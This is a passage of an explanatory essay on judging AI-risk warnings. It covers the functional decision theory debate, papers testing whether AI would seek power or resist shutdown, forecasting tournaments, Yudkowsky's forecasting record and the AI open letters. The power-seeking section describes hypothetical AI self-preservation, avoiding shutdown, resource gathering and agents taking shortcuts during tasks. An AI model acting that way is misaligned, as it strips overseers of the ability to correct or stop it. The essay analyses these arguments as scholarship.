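| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain | Smoke |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the last column mainly on the grounds that agents who choose this way end up with more utility.

### How other decision theorists received it

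Most decision theorists disagree with FDT on Newcomb's problem. Of the 48 who answered the question in a 2020 survey of philosophers, 73% favored taking both boxes and 21% favored one, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. The gap was much narrower among philosophers overall, with 39% for two boxes and 31% for one, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*.

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published his objections, which he rarely does. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he writes that he recommended major revisions and that the editors rejected the paper, which had already been through one round of major revisions. He thought it made a significant point but was unclear, neglected earlier work and argued badly for its main claims. He denies that the journal rejected it because Yudkowsky and Soares were outsiders, and he calls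 many of Yudkowsky's blog posts gems.

Schwarz also thinks functional decision theory (FDT) is wrong. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1, once. An FDT agent refuses, because blackmailers tend to avoid people who would refuse. Schwarz finds this insane, since the blackmail has already happened: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits he can't prove his judgment from neutral premises. He also agrees selfish agents might do better over a lifetime in a world like ours if they followed FDT. But a designer could get much the same benefit by building an agent that follows causal decision theory and has enough pride to refuse blackmailers and enough concern for others to cooperate.

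In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill asks the reader to choose between two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death. The right one is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box. MacAskill says that functional decision theory tells you to take the left box and burn, even though you can see the bomb. He takes it as basic that people who know exactly what each option will bring should choose the better one.

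Abram Demski, who defends a related theory, replied in the comments that we should judge a way of choosing by the probabilities in the problem's setup. People disposed to take the left box almost never find a bomb in it, so they save the $100 that people disposed to take the right box almost always pay. On these odds, taking the left box is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing about $10²⁶. Schwarz had answered a similar defense by saying he would rather test a theory across many decision problems, however people came to face them. Neither side has persuaded the other to adopt its measure of success.

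Functional decision theory (FDT) also has a technical gap, because it requires an agent to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it does not have. This is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is something other than 7336. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a false mathematical statement, so the supposition gives no guidance until someone supplies special rules for it. MacAskill calls FDT "a promissory note" for this reason. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024) focuses on this gap. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a theory of how several learning agents interact, uses FDT's core idea but avoids these suppositions because nobody has defined them well enough.

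FDT has also had some success. In May 2020 the *Journal of Philosophy* published *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Levinstein and Soares, which defends the theory and presents new counterexamples to both older theories. MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* had announced the acceptance and noted that philosophers once voted the journal the second best in their field. But according to *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a hostile blog post, no academic decision theorist has adopted FDT, not even Levinstein. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends taking both boxes and calls FDT "an interesting alternative."

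Yudkowsky has a better claim to the title "decision theorist" in his *TIME* byline than a skeptical reader might guess. He helped invent a theory that specialists discuss by name, and a leading journal has published a paper on it, though he did not co-write that paper. His own paper failed peer review, and most specialists take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, contrary to his theory. In Collins and Evans's terms, he has probably contributed to the field, as a dissenter whose main proposal is unfinished.

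None of this is much evidence about whether AI will kill people. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that the three theories agree in simple settings, where an act correlates only with what it causes. The government in the pause example is in such a setting, so its break-even point is 8% whichever theory it follows. Someone could be right about Newcomb's problem and badly wrong about *p*, or the reverse.

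### Would an AI with arbitrary goals seek power?

Decision theorists have more to contribute on one premise of the op-ed, instrumental convergence, which the line about atoms assumes. On this view, an AI with almost any final goal would also try to survive, keep its goals, improve itself and gather resources, because these help with nearly any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it to argue that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating superintelligence. Instrumental convergence is partly a claim about what a rational agent would choose, so decision theorists can check it with mathematics.

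In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random. She is no more likely to favor one possible future than another, and how much she would like one is independent of how much she would like the rest. He then asks what she would do if she maximized expected utility. His formula for expected utility works with causal, evidential and functional decision theory, so his analysis doesn't depend on which of them is right about Newcomb's problem.

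If Sia has only two options, each is as likely as the other to be her favorite. If she has three or more, she is somewhat biased toward options that leave less to chance. An option that could lead to many different futures gets a middling score, because the good and the bad average out. An option with a certain result is more likely to score very high or very low, and she picks the option with the highest score. The bias can be small. In Gallow's illustration, the three options have a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of being her favorite.

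Sia also tends to keep her desires and to prefer choices that leave her more choices later. Suppose someone offers her a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. She has a one in ten chance of taking the first prize, because she will take it only if she likes it better than all nine others. This preference can lead her to risk her life. If the safe option ends the game, while surviving a round of Russian roulette earns her another choice, random desires make her more likely to play. Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, self-improvement or gathering resources, and concludes that his results support Bostrom's "default outcome" weakly at best.

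The risk could still be well above 8%. Gallow proves that if Sia has *n* options, she chooses any given one with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. With three options this is 25%, so if one of the three were to get rid of humanity, the break-even calculation would favor a pause by a wide margin. With ten options the minimum is only about 0.2%. The result depends on which options a real AI would have, and Gallow thinks we can learn that, and what such an AI would want, only through empirical work.

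Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the original idea. He also gives an agent random goals, and he proves that power is useful for most of them under several definitions of power. But he proves that no such definition can rank all the options an agent might face, so knowing that an agent wants power often won't help predict what it does. The prediction improves when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because an option that lets it bring about any outcome is hard to beat, whatever its goals. Tarsney's result is therefore most worrying if the claim about capability in the opening section is true, which he does not try to show. He says he is unsure how much weight to give the wider argument for catastrophe.

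In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects to the inference that because power would be useful to an AI, the AI will take it, even if that means disempowering humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone arguing that AI will cause a catastrophe has to show that it would lack such scruples, or would override them on a huge scale.

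Thorstad also examines a theorem by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues. They showed that an agent does better by keeping its options open under most ways of assigning rewards to the states it can reach. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so most reward assignments favor avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland," a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. Because Dreamland has so many states, the same counting argument implies that most agents would choose to go there, and the danger of agents resisting shutdown would be easy to fix. Someone who replies that a clever agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same has given up the assumption that counting states predicts behavior.

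These objections show gaps in the arguments that AI will seek power, but they don't show that real AI systems will be safe. Tarsney makes the same point about earlier work by Gallow and Thorstad. Even goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that does best in Gallow's tests, is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

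Some of the premises are about real machines, and some of these have held up better than others. In 2025 Tarsney wrote that language models "aren't particularly agentic on their own," but that people could build agents out of them. He expected people to choose to do so, and by late 2026 developers routinely run models as agents, alone or in large teams, on work that would take a skilled person a day or more. The assumption of random desires, which Gallow granted only for the sake of argument, looks less realistic, because developers train these systems on human writing and then for particular kinds of behavior.

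Thorstad's main evidence that AI understands human values is harder to assess. He asked GPT-4o, a model he describes as far from the best, whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the search for a cancer cure. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This counts against the old fear that a machine would take a badly worded instruction literally because it didn't know any better. But a person can explain well why fraud is wrong and still commit it, and a chat about an imaginary case is similarly weak evidence of how an agent behaves many hours into a real task, when a shortcut would let it succeed.

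### Explosive growth and the value of the future

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) also challenges the idea that AI would improve itself until it was far beyond us, arguing that the growth assumptions behind it lack support. In Yudkowsky's 2016 model, growth continues without limit if *k*, the size of each improvement relative to the last, stays at 1 or above. If discoveries get harder to find, *k* will fall. If *k* starts at 1.2 and falls by 10% each round, the gains grow for two rounds and then shrink, and the total levels off at about eight times the first gain.

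By late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. This makes it much harder to dismiss the premise that AI can help improve AI. It doesn't show whether *k* is above or below 1, because the companies have also been spending far more on chips and staff, and faster progress could come from that spending or from AI. Researchers could learn something about *k* by measuring how much of the progress would remain if spending stayed flat, which makes this dispute easier to test than most others about superintelligence.

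A different argument of Thorstad's concerns how much a catastrophe would cost. Many people who worry about extinction think that preventing it has astronomical value, because so many people could live in the future. Harris (2023) summarizes Thorstad's reply, *High risk, low reward*. Its core is a short calculation. Suppose that every century humanity survives is worth *v*, and that the chance of extinction is *r* in each century. The expected value of the future is then

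$$v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \dots = v\,\frac{1-r}{r}$$

If the risk is 20% in every century, the future has an expected value of four centuries. Removing this century's risk entirely would raise that to five. The gain of one century is valuable but hardly astronomical, because the same danger returns in every later century. In this model, the higher we think the risk is in later centuries, the less we gain by reducing it in this one.

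The conclusion changes if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century and falls to 0.1% in every later one, removing this century's risk adds about 200 centuries. People who expect a safely built superintelligence to protect humanity afterward are assuming such a drop, and they need to argue for it. But Thorstad's calculation matters less for AI policy than it may seem, because a catastrophe that killed everyone alive today would be an enormous loss even if no one had expected humanity to last another century. The calculation reduces the 100 units in the pause example only for people who attributed most of them to the distant future.

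### When caution points the other way

The pause example also assumes that people should weigh good and bad outcomes strictly by their probabilities. Some decision theorists allow a cautious person to give extra weight to the worse outcomes. One simple rule for a choice with two outcomes is to start with the value of the worse one and add the difference between the two values, multiplied by the square of the probability of the better one. Under this rule, the person who puts the risk at 5% scores continuing at −9.75 and pausing at about −9.36, so she accepts the pause. The level of risk at which the two options score equally falls from 8% to about 4%.

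The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022) argues in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* that caution of this kind can count against those who warn about AI, even though it seems to favor them. His reason is that extinction may not be the worst outcome. The future could contain vast misery as well as vast happiness, and work that makes a long happy future more likely also makes a long miserable one more likely.

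Suppose a surviving humanity has a 70% chance of a future worth 100 and a 30% chance of one worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected utility of survival is 40. The cautious rule gives the better future a weight of 0.49 instead of 0.7, so survival is worth −100 + 0.49 × 200, or −2, and extinction ranks slightly higher. In a later version, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew concludes that such theories do not recommend the projects favored by longtermists, who hold that the most urgent priorities are those that affect the far future. He also concludes that the theories sometimes recommend bringing extinction forward.

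Pettigrew does not urge anyone to do so. He expects many readers to decide that one of the premises must be false, and he stays neutral about which. His argument shows how decision theory can make people who use a slogan like "better safe than sorry" specify which outcome would be worst, and by how much.

### Which decision theorists the public hears

Hardly any of this work has reached the public, whereas Yudkowsky's op-ed came up at the White House within a day. After *Philosophical Studies* published Thorstad's paper on the singularity, ExpertFile offered him to journalists as a source in a one-minute notice, *Arguments against the singularity* (2024). He explained his views at length on the specialist podcast Into AI Safety, in the episode *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. MacAskill's critique of FDT appeared on LessWrong, where many readers already knew both sides.

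Part of the difference comes from the writers' aims. Yudkowsky wanted to change government policy and wrote for people who could demand it. Gallow and Tarsney wrote for specialists, and "at best weakly support" makes a weaker headline than "everyone on Earth will die." Speed also matters, since Yudkowsky wrote his op-ed in a day, while a journal can take years to publish a paper.

AI safety funding doesn't seem to have kept skeptics quiet. Gallow wrote an early draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, on a philosophy fellowship from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns about extinction risk. The funding probably influenced which question he studied, but his answer was not the one that would have helped the Center's campaign most. Still, philosophers who publish on AI risk may not be a fair sample of the field, because a decision theorist who finds the subject silly has little reason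 to spend two years writing about it.

Editors and producers choose among these people for urgency, clarity and willingness to appear, none of which has much to do with being right, so a listener learns less from the label alone. Suppose there are 100 decision theorists, and each would have a 5% chance of becoming alarmed about AI even if there were no danger. If they made up their minds independently, there would be more than a 99% chance that at least one would be available to write an alarming op-ed. Such an op-ed is then almost as likely to appear in a safe world as in a dangerous one, so by Goldman's formula it should barely change readers' minds until they look at its reasons. The same is true of the skeptical philosopher whom a producer invites to reply.

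## Judging warnings by past predictions

Goldman thought that an expert's track record might be a novice's best evidence. Yudkowsky has been making predictions about technology since the 1990s, so readers of his op-ed could have checked his record. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel had already tried to do this in June 2022, nine months before the op-ed. He published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* on a forum for effective altruists, people who try to use evidence to find how to do the most good. Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" announcement had frightened some of them. Garfinkel argued that they should give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk no more weight than those of any other smart person who had thought about the subject for a long time.

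### Garfinkel's six examples

Two of the examples included dates that have passed. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology that could build things atom by atom to arrive "no later than 2010" and, by default, to wipe out humanity. In 2001 he apparently believed his own small team would build an AI that would surpass humans by 2020, and probably by 2010.

The third example comes from a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement using a deep insight and little computing power to write an AI that would then rewrite itself. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data, and both turned out to be central to the progress that followed. But Hanson also praised Cyc, a project to give computers common sense that now looks like a dead end, and Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky was more reasonable than Hanson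 on some other points.

The other three examples depend more on Garfinkel's own judgment. He thinks Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s based on arguments that still had large gaps, and later relied too heavily on a theorem about expected utility to predict how advanced AI would behave. Garfinkel also faults Yudkowsky for never publicly taking his failed predictions into account. Garfinkel later wrote that he might drop the theorem example because commenters had shown him a more favorable way to read it.

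Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. He had picked the ones that first came to mind from old papers and mailing lists he had read some years earlier, and hadn't wanted to spend the time on a thorough count. The list therefore can't show how often Yudkowsky was right, because a critic could find six misses in the record of someone who got 54 of 60 bold predictions right or someone who got four of ten right.

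Some commenters thought it unfair to bring up what Yudkowsky believed at 20, and compared the nanotechnology prediction to a silly high school essay. Garfinkel replied that very few people that age decide a technology will soon kill everyone, found an organization to prevent it and devote years to the work. He also pointed out that the old prediction closely resembles Yudkowsky's current one about AI. The resemblance is a good reason to count the old prediction, though a forecast Yudkowsky made at 20 is weaker evidence about his judgment in his forties than a recent one would be.

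The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the whole approach. He wrote that for people who break new ground, "a mixed track record is the price of entry," and that most people without one have never made a big claim. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but would correct for that and still take his general outlook more seriously than almost anyone else's. Garfinkel answered that originality is different from accuracy. The first person to take the laboratory-leak theory of COVID-19 seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true.

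Another AI researcher, Rohin Shah, gave an example of why the exact probability matters. Someone who is 99.99% sure that AI will kill everyone should think that preventing an extinction-level pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one future in 10,000, while someone who is 50% sure should think it does so in half of them. A charity deciding whether to fund pandemic research would act very differently depending on which number it believed. Ngo's advice suits researchers looking for ideas worth exploring, but *TIME*'s readers were in a position more like the charity's, since Yudkowsky was asking them to accept the risk of war.

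### Two forecasts of the same event

A better test is to compare the probabilities that different people gave for the same event before it happened. In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, a less pessimistic alignment researcher, each gave a probability that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for the world's best high school mathematicians.

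Christiano set out the terms the following February, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, under the usual time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%" and then stood by more than 16% for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025." His version was slightly easier to satisfy, because it allowed a few extra months and he rejected a requirement that the AI be open source. After emailing him, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16% for the bet, in which they staked only their reputations.

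In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google performed at gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad. Readers had set up a prediction market on whether this would happen, and it resolved to yes with Christiano's agreement. A description of that market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, records some confusion over whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of the year, but this didn't matter because the systems succeeded on the problems from the contest itself.

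The likelihood ratio, the same measure that Goldman applied to expert testimony, is the probability that one view gave the event divided by the probability that the other gave it:

$$\frac{P(\text{gold} \mid \text{Yudkowsky's view})}{P(\text{gold} \mid \text{Christiano's view})} = \frac{0.16}{0.08} = 2$$

A listener who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally should now give Yudkowsky two thirds of the weight and Christiano one third. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have favored Christiano by 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 to 1.

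The Brier score measures how far off a single forecast was. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible one.

| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Brier score (AI won gold) | Brier score if it had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | 0.006 |
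| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | 0.026 |

Both scores are poor, since an uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25. Yudkowsky was less wrong than Christiano, but he also thought gold was unlikely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that AI reached this level more than a decade earlier than forecasters predicted, so their error was common.

One such event shouldn't change anyone's mind very much. If 16% were exactly the right probability for questions of this kind, about one question in six would end in a surprise that doubled the odds in Yudkowsky's favor, and each of the others would lower those odds by about 9%. On average, it would take about 20 questions for the odds to double overall.

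Christiano also warned in advance that the question mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Neither man had spent more than a few hours on it. One commenter who sided with Yudkowsky believed that most people in deep learning would have put the probability above 16%. The result may therefore be better evidence that Christiano was unusually doubtful about AI in mathematics than that Yudkowsky was unusually farsighted.

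But Christiano had also written that a gold medal would raise his probability that AI would transform the economy by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. His probability of a "hard takeoff," in which AI far surpasses human ability in a very short time, would rise from 30% to perhaps 50%. By his own estimates, the result made two of Yudkowsky's premises more likely, though it had no direct bearing on whether people could control such an AI.

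Christiano and Yudkowsky had looked for a question closer to their real disagreement, but Christiano wrote that they couldn't find any clean ones "that would resolve before the end of days." Yudkowsky said that some of Christiano's expectations seemed much less likely to him, such as the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ended. Christiano was willing to bet on this, but found it hard to say when Yudkowsky would win, except when the end was too near for four more years of growth. Someone who expects a sudden catastrophe may expect the years before it to look fairly normal, which leaves very few predictions to score before it happens.

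### The forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested many more people on many more questions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, and 169 participants answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Slightly more than half were superforecasters, people selected for unusually accurate predictions in past tournaments. The rest were experts, some of them in AI.

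Participants worked through four stages, in which they made forecasts, explained their reasons and revised both in teams. The institute paid prizes for good explanations. It couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for distant questions it paid people for correctly predicting what the other participants would say. Hadshar, who summarized the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts:

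| Caused by AI by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 0.38% | 3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped that the two groups would learn from each other, but *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if people were patiently weighing clues about the future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will embarrass them soon. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried everyone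 else was.

Some participants had more ordinary explanations. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details by the time it came. Another thought comment threads were a poor way to discuss such complicated questions and had wanted to set up calls.

The Forecasting Research Institute later tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, and most of the skeptics were superforecasters.

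The tournament's experts can't be assumed to be typical of their fields. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Also, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been the ones who found the subject most compelling.

The way the institute asked for estimates may also have affected them. In a related survey of the public, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as one in a million, than when they answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected by the format, but nobody had tested this.

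### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. Both groups had underestimated AI, but the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on the Olympiad and on three benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models.

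| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The four tests in the table are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because a single surge in the ability of language models lay behind all of them. Someone who had expected that surge would have done well on all four. The tests would favor the experts by about 65 to 1 only if they were independent.

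The experts also expected faster progress in green technology than the superforecasters did, and there the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Experts in many fields may expect their technology to advance quickly, and AI may happen to be the field where it did.

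Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules: assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a good reason to prefer the median view of a large group to that of its most quoted member.

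### What surveys of researchers add

The best-known survey of AI researchers, which reached 2,778 of them in 2023, is now mainly of historical interest. Its median of 5% and mean of 16.2% come from one of several differently worded questions about extinction. Its median forecast for when AI would match humans was 2047, compared with 2061 in a survey published in 2018, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). That review leaves open whether researchers had learned from recent progress or were following an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years in the future. The 2047 forecast was 24 years away when it was made, so it also fits that habit.

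In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts about their reasons and found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a tool that its users can control, and tends to believe that it can be switched off if it misbehaves. The other sees advanced AI as an agent that will develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. About 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate them.

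Many of the experts didn't know the arguments they were judging. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% believed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. The safety researchers were somewhat less familiar with standard machine learning concepts.

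Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but one of his own results counts against this. Participants' views barely changed after they read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology. A short passage is a weak treatment, but one would expect it to have some effect if unfamiliarity were the main cause. His sample is also small. Only about 10% of the people he emailed responded, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship program that funded the study.

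When a new survey gives a different median, it is hard to know whether researchers have changed their minds or different researchers have answered. The Forecasting Research Institute now avoids this problem by questioning the same people repeatedly over three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In the first results, published in November 2025 in *Introducing LEAP*, experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast those effects would come.

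The institute later revised that report because it had misdescribed one question. The question asked panelists to predict how the panel would judge AI progress in the future, but readers had taken the answers for ordinary forecasts of that progress. The panel has since returned to some of its first questions. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported on a wave that asked again about AI's impact by 2040. A later wave, which the institute describes in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked for the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity. The 2022 tournament used the same death toll, so researchers can compare the answers.

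Headlines about expert opinion are often harder to compare. The study of 272 experts from the opening section found at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. That sounds far more alarming than the tournament's results, but a catastrophe in that study could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. An expert could expect several of those and still think extinction very unlikely.

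### From capabilities to catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were close to zero, meaning the most accurate participants were about as worried as the rest. These results don't support the idea that the public should rely on the best forecasters of AI progress to judge its danger.

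This result is weaker than it sounds because only some of the 38 questions were about AI, so a person could score well by accurately predicting other things, such as hydrogen prices. The most and least worried participants also gave similar answers to most of the short-term questions. When both groups make the same prediction, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the outcome can't show which group is right about 2100.

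The researcher Luke Muehlhauser concluded in a review, cited in *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, that nobody has good data on whether skill at short-range forecasting extends to long-range forecasting. In the tournament, the people who best predicted other participants' answers gave lower estimates of AI risk. But superforecasters did better at this mainly because they were good at predicting one another, and many of them have been discussing forecasts together for years.

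There are also reasons to give some weight to accurate predictions about capabilities. One reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that several forecasters and groups with excellent recent records put the risk from AI higher than the typical superforecaster does. He admitted that this was a handful of cases, and that he might have noticed them because he agreed with them.

The superforecasters' own answers provide a better reason. After the tournament, the institute asked participants how likely extinction would be if AI that could fully replace human labor arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports the medians for those who answered:

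| Extinction risk | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' estimate relative to superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI, by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 9 times |
| By 2100, if such AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 times |
| By 2200, if such AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 times |

Superforecasters believed that extinction would be more than four times as likely if AI of this kind came by 2070. They have since learned that they underestimated AI progress, so by their own reasoning most of them should now give a higher figure than they did in 2022. It wouldn't have to be as high as Yudkowsky's. Even a superforecaster who became certain that such AI would come by 2070 would put the risk of extinction by 2100 at only 1%, below the 8% break-even point in the earlier pause example.

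The shrinking gap in the last row suggests that much of the dispute was about when extinction might happen. The exact ratios are uncertain because only about 20 experts answered and the later questions defined extinction more loosely. Some of the remaining disagreement was about control and consequences, which higher scores on a mathematics test don't settle. Skeptical teams argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places, and that humans would fight back. Worried teams replied that an AI might need to succeed only once.

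The next large group of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the likelihood ratio will be 9 to 1 in the experts' favor. That would be much stronger evidence than the Olympiad gave for Yudkowsky over Christiano, but only about how fast AI would advance.

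## Signed statements and the weight of names

A track record takes years to build, and few readers look one up. A signed statement offers a quicker basis for trust by putting many eminent names under a short text. Between March 2023 and November 2026, campaigners and AI company employees published at least seven such statements about the dangers of AI.

### The pause letter

The open letter that Yudkowsky refused to sign in March 2023 came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to let outsiders verify the pause. Some people took this for a ban on AI research. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) explained that labs could continue other research and keep selling their existing systems.

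Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signers at launch. They were a mixed group. The first three that the Future of Life Institute named in its newsletter were Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI; Steve Wozniak, who cofounded Apple; and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Of the three, only Bengio had the expertise to contribute to AI research.

Some of the signatures were false. The Institute didn't check identities at first, and for a while the list included China's president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun said on Twitter that he hadn't signed and disagreed with the premise. The Institute then stopped adding names while it verified those it had. The total is also uncertain. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) puts it at over 50,000 within two months, while the Institute's own count is a little over 30,000. Some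 of the difference may be signatures that nobody verified. The petition against the climate consensus in Anderson's example also had more than 30,000 signers, so a total of this size proves little by itself.

The genuine signers didn't all have the same worry. GBH (2023) reported that Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, signed although he disagreed with people who feared that self-improving machines were near. It also quoted a critic who called Elon Musk's signature hypocritical because Tesla had fought accountability for its self-driving cars. Musk announced his own AI company that July.

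Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students writing for a course, asked early signers of the letter calling for a six-month AI pause why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, heard from 37 and spoke to 21. Almost none had signed in the hope of getting the pause, and a large majority didn't expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter described. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" but valued a public statement that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Another signer hadn't read the whole letter. Some wanted to alert regulators, and one thought the letter would give cautious companies an excuse to slow down. Many worried most about misinformation, fraud or sloppy engineering, though a few did fear extinction.

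The study shows that some prominent people signed the letter without believing its most alarming claims, but not how common each motive was among all the signers. Only about a quarter of the people emailed for the study replied, and signers with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves.

No lab paused. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, a summary of the main statements, notes that research continued and that AI systems are now substantially more powerful than the original GPT-4. One of the signers Struckman and Kupiec interviewed thought the companies had slowed somewhat, but admitted that nobody could know how fast they would have moved otherwise.

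### Hinton's departure and the one-sentence statement

On May 1, 2023, the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Hinton had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, with Bengio and LeCun for their work on neural networks. He said he left so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He no longer believed that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. He hadn't signed the pause letter because he didn't want to criticize Google or other companies while he still worked at Google.

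Hinton does well on several of Goldman's tests. He had contributory expertise on what neural networks can do, he no longer had an employer to protect, and he had changed his mind in a way that cast doubt on the value of his life's work. None of this made him an authority on pandemics or treaties, but his departure made it harder to dismiss fear of AI as something only outsiders felt.

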